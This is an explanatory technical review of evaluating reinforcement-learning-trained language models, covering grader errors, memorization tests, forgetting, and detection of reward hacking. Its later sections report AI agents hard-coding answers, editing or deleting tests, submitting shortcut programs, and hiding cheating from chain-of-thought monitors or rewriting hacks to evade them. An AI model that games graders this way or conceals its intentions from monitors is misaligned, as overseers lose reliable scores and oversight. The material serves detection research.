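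Small formatting changes can make a grader reject a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the library's default setting. These figures depend on Xin's choice of rewrites, so they are not error rates for real model outputs.

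One of the four graders also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500 in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

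The table uses invented numbers to show how such errors can distort the split. In the first and last rows, the training grader makes no mistakes.

| Reference grader's error | What happened in training | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 14% of correct outputs | Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 | Grader part: 0 | Grader part: 0.056 |
| Accepts half of the exploit's outputs | Accuracy stayed at 0.60 and false positives rose from 0.05 to 0.30 | Grader part: 0.25 | Grader part: 0.125 |
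| Rejects 8% of correct outputs on training problems and 22% on held-out ones | Accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.70 on both sets | Problem part: 0 | Problem part: 0.056 |

In the first row, the reference score rises from 0.344 to 0.688. A constant rejection rate removes more points as accuracy improves, so it isn't a fixed bias in the sense of *Rubric Dropout*, and it makes real progress look like exploitation. In the second row, the shared error hides half of the exploit and makes accuracy appear to rise from 0.625 to 0.75. The last row would look like memorization. Its uneven rejection is plausible when the held-out problems are harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

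### Correcting the reference score

A developer who knows the reference grader's error rates can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of correct outputs the grader accepts, and $q_0$ the share of wrong outputs it rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share it accepts overall as

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for true accuracy gives

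$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the first row of the table, $p = 0.688$, $q_1 = 0.86$ and $q_0 = 1$, so the formula gives the true accuracy of 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same formula, estimates the two rates from a sample with known correct labels, and adds a confidence interval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then small. For the model judge on MATH-500, the denominator is about 0.50, so a standard error of 0.02 in the acceptance rate becomes 0.04 in the corrected accuracy, before counting uncertainty in the error rates.

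Training can also change the grader's error rates. In the table's second row, the reference grader accepts 6.25% of wrong outputs before training and 37.5% afterwards, because more of the wrong outputs use the exploit. Correcting the final score with the earlier rate gives an accuracy of 0.73, but the true accuracy is 0.60. The labelled sample therefore has to include outputs from the checkpoint being studied. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

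A panel of judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on whether one sentence follows from another. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

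With the measured correlation of 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

The panel in the rubric study has a similar limit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured its agreement with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than its best single member. The strong training grader scored 80.2 and 80.1. When that grader and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate under the strong grader may be panel error. The weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the rising exploitation rate under it is harder to attribute to panel error.

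An exploit that works on the training grader can also work on the reference grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model trained against a small reasoning judge scored highly with a much stronger reference judge by writing outputs that did not answer the request, so re-grading with the stronger judge would have shown only a small grader part. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that training tolerates incorrect rewards, warns that agreement with a stronger grader does not prove that an output is correct. People checking the outputs should therefore read a random sample of those that both graders accept, as well as those on which they disagree.

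## Comparing results problem by problem

Re-grading shows how much of the gap comes from the grader, but an average doesn't show which problems produced the rest. The table gives invented scores for two runs that start from the same model and each widen the gap by 10 points. The held-out problems come from another source and have a stricter grader, so the gap could have several explanations.

| | Passes in training | Before training | After the concentrated run | After the even run |
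|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 training problems | 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 80 training problems | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| All 100 training problems | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Held-out problems | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the concentrated run, only the problems that the model saw 50 times improved, which suggests memorization. In the even run, every training problem improved a little, which is consistent with either a narrow fit or a grader exploit that works on many problems. Memorization could explain the even run only if 45 extra passes had no effect.

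The concentrated pattern is weaker evidence if the training recipe determines which problems are repeated, since some recipes repeat problems with mixed results more often. A developer can avoid this by choosing the repeated problems at random before training.

### What each explanation predicts

Repetition is one of several properties to compare. The next table shows how the gain on a training problem, as scored by the training grader, should vary with each property under each explanation.

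| Explanation | More repetition | Starting difficulty | Weaker grader on that problem | Same problem with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized correct answers | Larger gain | Gain where the model sometimes succeeds | No effect | Gain mostly disappears |
| Narrow fit | Little effect | Gain where the model sometimes succeeds | No effect | Gain remains |
| Shared grader exploit | Little effect | Largest gain where honest success is rare | Larger gain | Gain remains, but not under the reference grader |
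| Capacity limit | No effect | No gain beyond the limit | No effect | Both versions stay unsolved |

Comparing problems by difficulty distinguishes the explanations least well, because most of them predict large gains on problems that the model solves occasionally. The comparison can also mislead when hard problems have weaker graders, because gains from exploiting a grader then look like an effect of difficulty. Auditing the tasks before training can help rank their graders by reliability, and comparing problems of similar difficulty across those ranks then removes some of the confusion.

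When the numbers in the problems are changed, a narrow fit and an exploit shared across problems produce similar results, and a reference grader has to score the outputs to tell them apart. An exploit that works on only one problem looks like a memorized answer.

### Matched variants

A matched variant keeps a problem's structure but changes its numbers or wording. If the original asks how fast a tap flows when it fills a 60-litre tank in 5 minutes, a variant might use 84 litres and 6 minutes. A model that has only stored the answer 12 will fail the variant, whose answer is 14.

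New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so the comparison needs scores from before training. For $n$ pairs, let $a_i$ be the pass rate on an original problem and $b_i$ the pass rate on its variant. The average difference in gains is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(a_i^{\text{after}} - a_i^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(b_i^{\text{after}} - b_i^{\text{before}}\right)\right]$$

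If the originals go from 0.40 to 0.80 and the variants from 0.35 to 0.45, $D$ is 0.30, so 30 of the 40 points gained on the originals did not carry over to the variants. If the variants reach 0.74 instead, $D$ is 0.01, and memorized answers can't account for much of the gain.

Variants of held-out problems are a useful control because the model never trained on the originals. If $D$ is 0.05 on these variants, something about the rewriting must make them harder for the trained model, perhaps awkward numbers that push its solutions past the token limit. The developer should subtract that 0.05 before attributing the rest to memorization.

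Rewording a problem is a weaker test than changing its numbers because the answer stays the same, and a model may recognize the problem and give the memorized answer. But a model that has learned a procedure for one particular problem could solve it with new numbers and still fail other problems from the same source, so fresh problems from that source are still necessary.

### Small groups and lucky problems

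Training usually samples only a few rollouts per problem. With eight rollouts and a true pass rate of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25. Each checkpoint would need about 200 rollouts to detect a 10-point change on a single problem at two standard errors.

Averages over many problems are much more precise. If each of the four pass rates in $D$ is estimated from 16 rollouts and the true rates are near one half, sampling noise gives $D$ a standard deviation of 0.25 for a single pair. When $D$ is averaged over 200 pairs, sampling noise alone gives a standard error of 0.018, and real differences between pairs increase it.

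Averaging does not help if the developer picks problems for their high reward. Suppose 1,000 problems all have a true pass rate of 0.5. With eight rollouts each, about 35 of them will score at least seven out of eight by luck, averaging 0.89. Their variants would average 0.50, and the 39-point drop would look like memorization even though the model had memorized nothing. This effect is called regression to the mean.

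The bias is smaller when true pass rates vary, but it does not disappear. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true rate of problems with $x$ successes in $m$ rollouts is

$$\frac{x+1}{m+2}$$

For a problem solved in eight of eight rollouts, the estimate is 0.90 rather than 1. The remedy is the same as for picking the best checkpoint: measuring the selected problems again with fresh rollouts.

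### Gains and losses behind a flat average

A flat validation curve can mean that nothing is changing, or that the model gains some problems while losing others. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, distinguished these cases by comparing every pair of checkpoints. Their learning matrix records the share of validation problems that the model solves at a later step $j$ but not at an earlier step $i$. Their forgetting matrix records the share that it solves at step $i$ but not at step $j$. The change in the share solved is therefore

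$$\text{solved}_j - \text{solved}_i = L_{ij} - F_{ij}$$

One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and sampled 32 solutions per validation problem. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled around step 140. After that, the model kept solving new problems but also failed on some it had solved before, with forgetting rates often above 10% and as high as 35%.

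Some of this turnover may be noise. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of 32 attempts is correct, a problem with a constant pass rate of 3% per attempt counts as solved 62% of the time. Between two checkpoints, it would appear newly learned about 23% of the time and forgotten equally often. But noise alone would produce the same rates however far apart the checkpoints were, and Zeng and colleagues found more forgetting between distant checkpoints, which suggests real change.

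They also tried to recover the lost solutions by collecting correct solutions from the whole run, fine-tuning the starting model on them, and restarting reinforcement learning from the result. Repeating this cycle raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks to 55.7%, compared with 48.3% for ordinary training. A capacity limit therefore can't fully explain the original plateau.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied the same process in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text. They call it correct-set turnover. A problem counts as mastered when all its rollouts are correct. If $M_t$ is the set of mastered problems at step $t$, the retention rate after $\Delta$ more steps is

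$$\frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

Once the model has mastered a problem, that problem produces no updates of its own. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and if they make the model worse at the mastered problem, nothing corrects this until the model samples a wrong answer to it again.

With ordinary GRPO, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising, reaching about 190 out of roughly 500 by step 450. Part of that rise occurs because a problem solved once by luck counts as "previously solved" from then on, so even a model that had stopped changing would accumulate apparent losses.

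The same caution applies to training problems the model has already mastered. When Qin and colleagues gave the model such problems again, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) produced both correct and wrong rollouts. If the model's pass rate on a problem stayed at 97%, a group of eight rollouts would still include both 22% of the time, so the 21% figure alone does not establish forgetting.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. Starting from a single checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the more retention fell relative to immediate review. Lucky selection can't explain that trend because both conditions used the same problems.

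Qin and colleagues also sampled 64 rollouts on each of 700 validation problems before and after GRPO. The last column gives the share of problems whose measured pass rate fell.

| Pass rate before training | Problems | Average before | Average after | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0.000 | 0.101 | 0% |
| Above 0%, up to 10% | 137 | 0.047 | 0.443 | 24.1% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 0.187 | 0.630 | 20.0% |
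| 30–50% | 55 | 0.403 | 0.699 | 21.8% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 0.591 | 0.835 | 16.3% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 0.806 | 0.859 | 21.1% |
| 90–100% | 87 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 12.6% |

Overall, the average rose from 0.269 to 0.486, while 13% of the problems got worse. That percentage counts small declines the same as large ones. In the easiest group, 12.6% of problems got worse although the average barely moved, so many of those declines are probably noise. Average changes within each group are more reliable than counts of problems that improved or got worse.

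The largest gains were on problems that the model had solved up to 30% of the time, and none of these problems were in the training set. The same pattern on training problems is therefore not evidence of memorization.

Forgetting could still widen the gap, because the model can relearn forgotten training problems when it sees them again, but it doesn't train on held-out problems. Suppose the model learns 15% of the training problems and forgets 5% between two checkpoints, while it learns 12% of the held-out problems and forgets 12%. The gap grows by 10 points, 3 from faster learning on the training problems and 7 from less forgetting. This extra retention counts as memorization, even if the model hasn't stored any answers. Neither study computed these rates for both sets, so how often forgetting widens the gap is unknown.

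More repetition does not necessarily mean a larger gap, because reviewing old problems can also help on new ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced about 2% of the training prompts with reviews of mastered problems, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25% to 64.06%. Accuracy was 62.92% when the reviewed problems were instead drawn at random from those already seen.

### Testing whether a model trained on a problem

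Developers know which problems they used in their own run, but often not what went into the model's earlier training. If that earlier training included held-out problems, held-out accuracy may be too high and the gap too small. Developers can use membership tests to look for signs of such exposure in the model's behaviour. Researchers usually report a test's performance as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training problem above a randomly chosen unseen one, with 0.5 being chance.

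Supervised training makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, so many tests for training data look for unusually high probabilities. This signal is weak after RLVR. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500, and held out 64 other MATH-500 problems. After two passes, a test based on the probability of the written solutions had an AUC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 after two passes of supervised training.

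RLVR lowered the probability of the written solutions by almost the same amount for training and unseen problems. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was based on the final answer, plus a small formatting bonus, and not on the written solution.

Accuracy rose from 0.141 to 0.170 on the training problems and fell from 0.132 to 0.088 on the unseen ones, leaving a small gap of 0.082 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.159). More than half of the increase in the gap came from the fall on unseen problems. Memorizing answers to the training problems would not obviously cause that fall.

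In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RL-MIA by planting known problems in RL training. They added half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems to a larger mathematics collection. They also used two kinds of generated logic puzzle, which could not have appeared in pretraining.

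Their own test, Self-Critique, asks the model for a solution and then a different one, and compares how uncertain the model is at each token of the two. Very similar patterns of uncertainty suggest that the model can't leave a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for perplexity, a standard measure based on token probabilities. Each AIME comparison has only 15 problems on either side, so its AUC has a standard error of about 0.1.

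Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, instead measure how similar a model's repeated outputs are. They sample 32 outputs per problem and compute the edit distance between every pair, which is the share of text that must change to turn one output into the other. For each output they keep the distance to its nearest neighbour, then average the $k = 10$ smallest of these:

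$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\mathrm{NN}_{(t)}$$

A low value means that at least some outputs form tight clusters. Across eight models, the average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity. On the four models trained with RL-MIA's logic puzzles, Self-Critique scored 0.43 to 0.54, well below the results that Tao and colleagues reported, so its performance seems to depend on details of the training or test setup.

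Outputs can be similar without memorization, because a model that has learned a reliable method will tend to repeat it. Between steps 50 and 200 of one run, the number of recurring fragments of mathematical reasoning rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. Paraphrasing the training problems lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the test does not depend on their exact wording.

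The choice of unseen problems also affects these results. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.67 on the four publicly released models, where the seen and unseen problems came from different sources, and 0.53 on the four with planted puzzles. The higher AUC may reflect differences in difficulty or earlier exposure rather than RL training.

The same concern applies to Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, who found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68 for perplexity on two released models. They compared 30 training problems per model with 30 problems from AIME 2026, a newer competition. Their own test uses a form of matched variant. For each question, they generate similar questions, remove a key piece of information from each, and measure how far the model's internal activations shift. If the original shifts by $S_0$ and the similar questions by $\mu_S$ on average, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$,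 the main score is approximately

$$\frac{S_0 - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

Combining this with two other measures of the activations gave AUCs of 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three models. With so few problems, the AUC of 0.54 is indistinguishable from chance.

Even with the best of these results, the test would be unreliable for checking a whole held-out set. On one model, it correctly flagged 46% of training problems and wrongly flagged 5% of unseen ones. If 25 of 500 held-out problems had leaked into training, it would flag about 12 of them, along with about 24 that had not leaked.

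### From exposure to memorization

In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DIBA, a method for detecting which problems a model was trained on. It compares the model before and after RLVR, using changes in pass rates and token probabilities. They drew the training and unseen problems from the same part of MATH, so the two sets did not differ in source. DIBA's AUC was near chance early in training and rose as the gap between training and held-out reward widened.

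That relationship is partly automatic, because DIBA uses pass rates as one of its inputs. If training problems have higher pass rates than unseen ones, the gap and the AUC both increase, whatever caused the difference. DIBA also wrongly flagged some easy unseen problems as training problems when the trained model did well on them.

Liu and colleagues then split the problems by what had happened to them. The ranges cover two model sizes and two training algorithms.

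| Problems | AUC |
|---|---|
| All attempts correct before and after training | 0.49–0.55 |
| All attempts wrong before and after training | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

With GRPO, DIBA could partly identify training problems that the model never solved (AUCs of 0.66 and 0.69). Those problems added nothing to the measured rise in training accuracy, so exposure can be detectable without contributing to the gap. DIBA could barely detect exposure to problems that the model had already mastered.

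The model must be exposed to a problem during the run to memorize it then, but it is exposed to every training problem, including those that taught it a general skill. In the test-set experiment described earlier, exposure to the test problems gave almost no advantage. A positive membership test on a held-out problem is therefore a reason to replace the problem or compare it with matched variants, but it is not evidence that the model memorized the answer.

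## Reading the transcripts

Scores can show that the two graders disagree, but not whether the disputed outputs are tricks, honest mistakes or correct answers that the reference grader rejected. To find out, someone has to read transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did on each problem.

### Which transcripts to read

The best outputs to read first are those that the training grader accepted and the reference grader rejected, because they produce the grader part of the gap. If the pass rate on some problems jumps between two checkpoints, the outputs from just before and just after the jump may also show what changed. A random sample of all accepted outputs serves as a control that shows how common a suspicious habit is in ordinary successes, and it may include exploits that both graders accept. Readers should not know which group or checkpoint a transcript came from, because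 someone who expects a trick is more likely to mistake an honest error for one.

Reading can also divide the grader part by cause. In the first four-cell example, the grader part ended at 0.20 on the training problems. Suppose the training grader accepts everything that the reference grader accepts, and a reader examines 100 random outputs on which the two graders disagree. If 60 are tricks, 30 are honest mistakes and 10 are correct answers, then tricks account for about 12 of the 20 percentage points, honest mistakes for 6, and errors by the reference grader for 2. The standard error on the 12 points is about one point.

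### How many transcripts to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share $f$ of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 299. A reader who finds no examples in a random sample of 50 can rule out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that occur in more than about 6% of transcripts.

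These figures hold only if the reader recognizes the behaviour every time. A reader who notices it 60% of the time needs 498 transcripts instead of 299. The transcripts must also be independent, so reading one rollout from each of many problems is better than reading many rollouts from a few.

Which checkpoint and group of outputs a reader samples from can matter more than how many transcripts they read. Before training, the model in the LeetCode experiment described earlier tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its outputs, so a reader would have needed about 3,300 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. After 200 steps, almost any transcript would have shown one. Similarly, if a behaviour appears in 1% of all outputs but in 10% of those on which the graders disagree, reading 29 of those disagreements gives a 95% chance of seeing it.

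### What counts as evidence

| Explanation | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The answer matches the key although the reasoning leads elsewhere, and the model repeats it when the numbers change | A short or confident solution |
| Narrow fit | The model applies a method from training to a problem where it does not work | A wrong answer to an unfamiliar problem |
| Grader exploit | A step raises the score without helping to solve the problem, and the output loses its reward without that step | A failed hidden test, or a stated wish to pass the tests |
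| Capacity limit | Many varied attempts break down at the same point | One failed attempt, or a statement that the problem is too hard |

Some of this evidence requires running an experiment as well as reading the transcripts. An answer that does not follow from the reasoning could come from memory, a leak in the prompt or a lucky guess, and changing the numbers in the problem helps to tell these apart. The evidence for a capacity limit is the weakest, because a model that always fails at the same point might still succeed after different training.

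### EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared several automatic ways of detecting reward hacking with human review. They gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, test cases and a script to run them, and could edit any of these files. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

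They looked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, for changes to the test files, and for submissions that a language-model judge flagged. A person then reviewed the flagged cases. The table shows the results on the 145 problems with clear requirements.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
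| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The other nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but for the input 1 its tests accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine (44%), Claude Code on three (33%) and Gemini CLI on two (22%). In total, the agents hacked in 9 of 27 attempts on ambiguous problems and 5 of 435 on clear ones. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the difference between ambiguous and clear problems is large, because a program that solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of passing the tests for some of the ambiguous ones.

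Failing a hidden test was a poor indicator of hacking. On the clear problems, nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two were hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts. Each honest program failed only one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. This supports Countdown-Code's warning that a hidden-test failure does not prove hard-coding.

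The hidden tests also did not reveal the other three hacks on clear problems. Two were programs by Claude Code that hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. In the third, Gemini CLI changed the test script but submitted a correct program. None of the three was a false positive, so they would not have widened the gap. Gemini CLI's five deletions, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a habit of cleaning up test files, would not have widened it either, because they came after a correct program had passed. The unwanted behaviour found by file-edit detection therefore earned no undeserved reward.

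The model judges did better. They read the problem and the final program, but not the tests or the rest of the transcript. Across 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission as a hack and missed no known hacks on clear problems. On ambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two hacks. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge couldn't see that test, so it could easily have mistaken code written to pass it for an ordinary bug.

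These scores are based on only 12 confirmed hacks, about four of which were on clear problems. A judge that caught all four could still miss up to half of such hacks, at 95% confidence. People checked only some of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so the true number of misses may be higher. The study tested finished agents, so it can't show how these behaviours change during training.

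### Best effort or exploit

The heuristic solutions are the hardest to classify. One of Claude Code's programs searched exhaustively when the input was small and printed 0 when it was large. The agent may have failed to find a full solution and written the best partial one it could, or it may have chosen 0 because that answer usually passes. Gabor and colleagues call such programs misaligned but do not count them as reward hacking. Three of these programs passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

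If the visible tests had been the training grader, 70 of Claude Code's programs for the clear problems would have earned the reward. Nine of these were wrong: six heuristic solutions, two honest mistakes and one hard-coded program. With the hidden tests as the reference grader, the grader part would be 4.1 points, although the true share of false positives was 6.2%. Obvious hacking would account for only 0.7 points.

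To explain the gap, a developer needs to know only whether training makes the shortcut more common, not what the model intended. Heuristic solutions made up 9% of the 70 accepted programs. If that share rose to 25% over a training run, the grader would be reinforcing the shortcut, even if every program looked like a sincere attempt. Adding tests with large inputs and nonzero answers would remove the reward for the shortcut.

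### Exploits and honest failures with the same score

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests whether judges can tell exploits from failures, using a task in which both can produce identical scores. An agent had to check a list of orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete, but it could mark an order complete without checking it or remove an order from the list.

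Kezendirane replayed each run and repaired its final state by restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported completion marks. If the score fell after the repair, the manipulation had raised the original score. The table shows three scripted runs with six orders.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
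| Finished three and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished three and removed the others | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model judges then read 60 unscripted runs by a small agent, including 14 with exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. A judge with 8 billion parameters caught 13 of the 14 exploits with one set of instructions, but it also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another set, it caught only four exploits and flagged no honest failures. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine exploits and flagged one honest failure. Its AUC for separating exploits from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a wide 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.93. A simple program that looked for the two known tricks caught all 14 exploits and flagged one honest failure.

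The judges had more trouble with an exploit that their instructions did not mention. In 25 scripted runs, the agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the completed share without advancing the task. Gemini usually noticed the extra work but never flagged it, even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The smaller judge, reading the full log, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest failures, but its explanations described removals that never happened. A developer should check a judge's explanation against the record and not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that the model has found no new exploit.

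### Longer transcripts

Judges that do well on short contest programs can fail on long transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing at least one hack. The median transcript had 264 commands, of which one was part of a hack. Judges had to identify the exact commands involved in a hack, and the best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were hacks with the share of hacks that the judge found. Most of the hacks had been inserted into honest transcripts, and the benchmark has no clean transcripts for measuring false alarms.

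Comparing transcripts helps judges detect reward hacking. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the best judge scored 63% when it read several coding transcripts together and 45% when it read them one at a time. The benchmark has 517 synthetic transcripts, 249 of them honest, and judges generally did better when a group contained more honest examples. RLVR already produces a group of rollouts for every problem, so a developer can compare those.

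Human and model judges also need the grader's source code and the record of how the grader reached its result. The transcript shows what the agent tried, the source code shows which attempts could affect the score, and the record shows which ones did. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the task, transcript and final result of 40 runs, and the model classified only 36% of them correctly.

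### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, and this text sometimes states a plan to cheat. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, credit Baker and colleagues (2025) with introducing a second language model, or monitor, to look for such plans. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught more exploits than one that saw only the outcome. But models trained heavily to avoid being flagged by the monitor learned to keep exploiting the grader while hiding their intentions.

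Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a test of the company's monitor for Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes on a varied set of known reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a severe alert. Those it missed included doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a model grader accepted it. Either could look like ordinary incomplete or mistaken work.

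Anthropic also had the model rewrite detectable hacks to look less suspicious. After a single rewrite, every hack still raised a severe alert. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer raised one. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. However, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic does not know how much this affected what the model writes.

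Reasoning can be uninformative even when training never penalizes it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted the stated task. One reward required answers to exceed the word limit in the prompt. Another favoured answers from Gemini over equally good ones from Claude, and a third favoured programs that passed only some tests. After training, the models hacked in 87% of outputs on average, but a monitor that read only the prompt and reasoning flagged just 18% of those hacks. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

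The contradiction was not essential. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the reasoning became less informative for two models and more informative for one. For this hack, though, counting the words in the output would have been enough to detect it.

Yan and Hewitt also found a way to identify what a reward favours without relying on the model's stated reasons. A language model compared outputs that had earned different rewards on the same prompts and proposed eight descriptions of the reward. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt. In one case, the description they kept was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. A developer could use the same method to look for an unknown exploit, because it works from outputs and rewards.

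*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It measured whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because a model can explain its work fully on ordinary problems and still leave out a habit it learned from a faulty reward. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is therefore only weak evidence against an exploit, though a stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of one if the model then carries it out.

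### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues developed a test that does not depend on the content of the reasoning. It is based on the idea that using an exploit usually takes less work than solving the real problem, so a model that uses one can often earn the reward before it finishes reasoning.

They cut the model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately, and measured the average training reward at each point. For mathematics, they sampled five answers per cut. If $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward after a share $x$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

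$$A = \int_0^1 \bar r(x)\,dx$$

The rewards below are invented.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Model copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The starting model is assumed not to hack, so the test counts an output as a hack if its area exceeds that model's average.

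In one mathematics experiment, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and models learned to reason normally and then add a minus sign. That reasoning contained little that a monitor could detect, but when Wang and colleagues cut it short, the models already gave negative answers. In programming experiments, models could copy a leaked solution or earn the reward by including the word "else".

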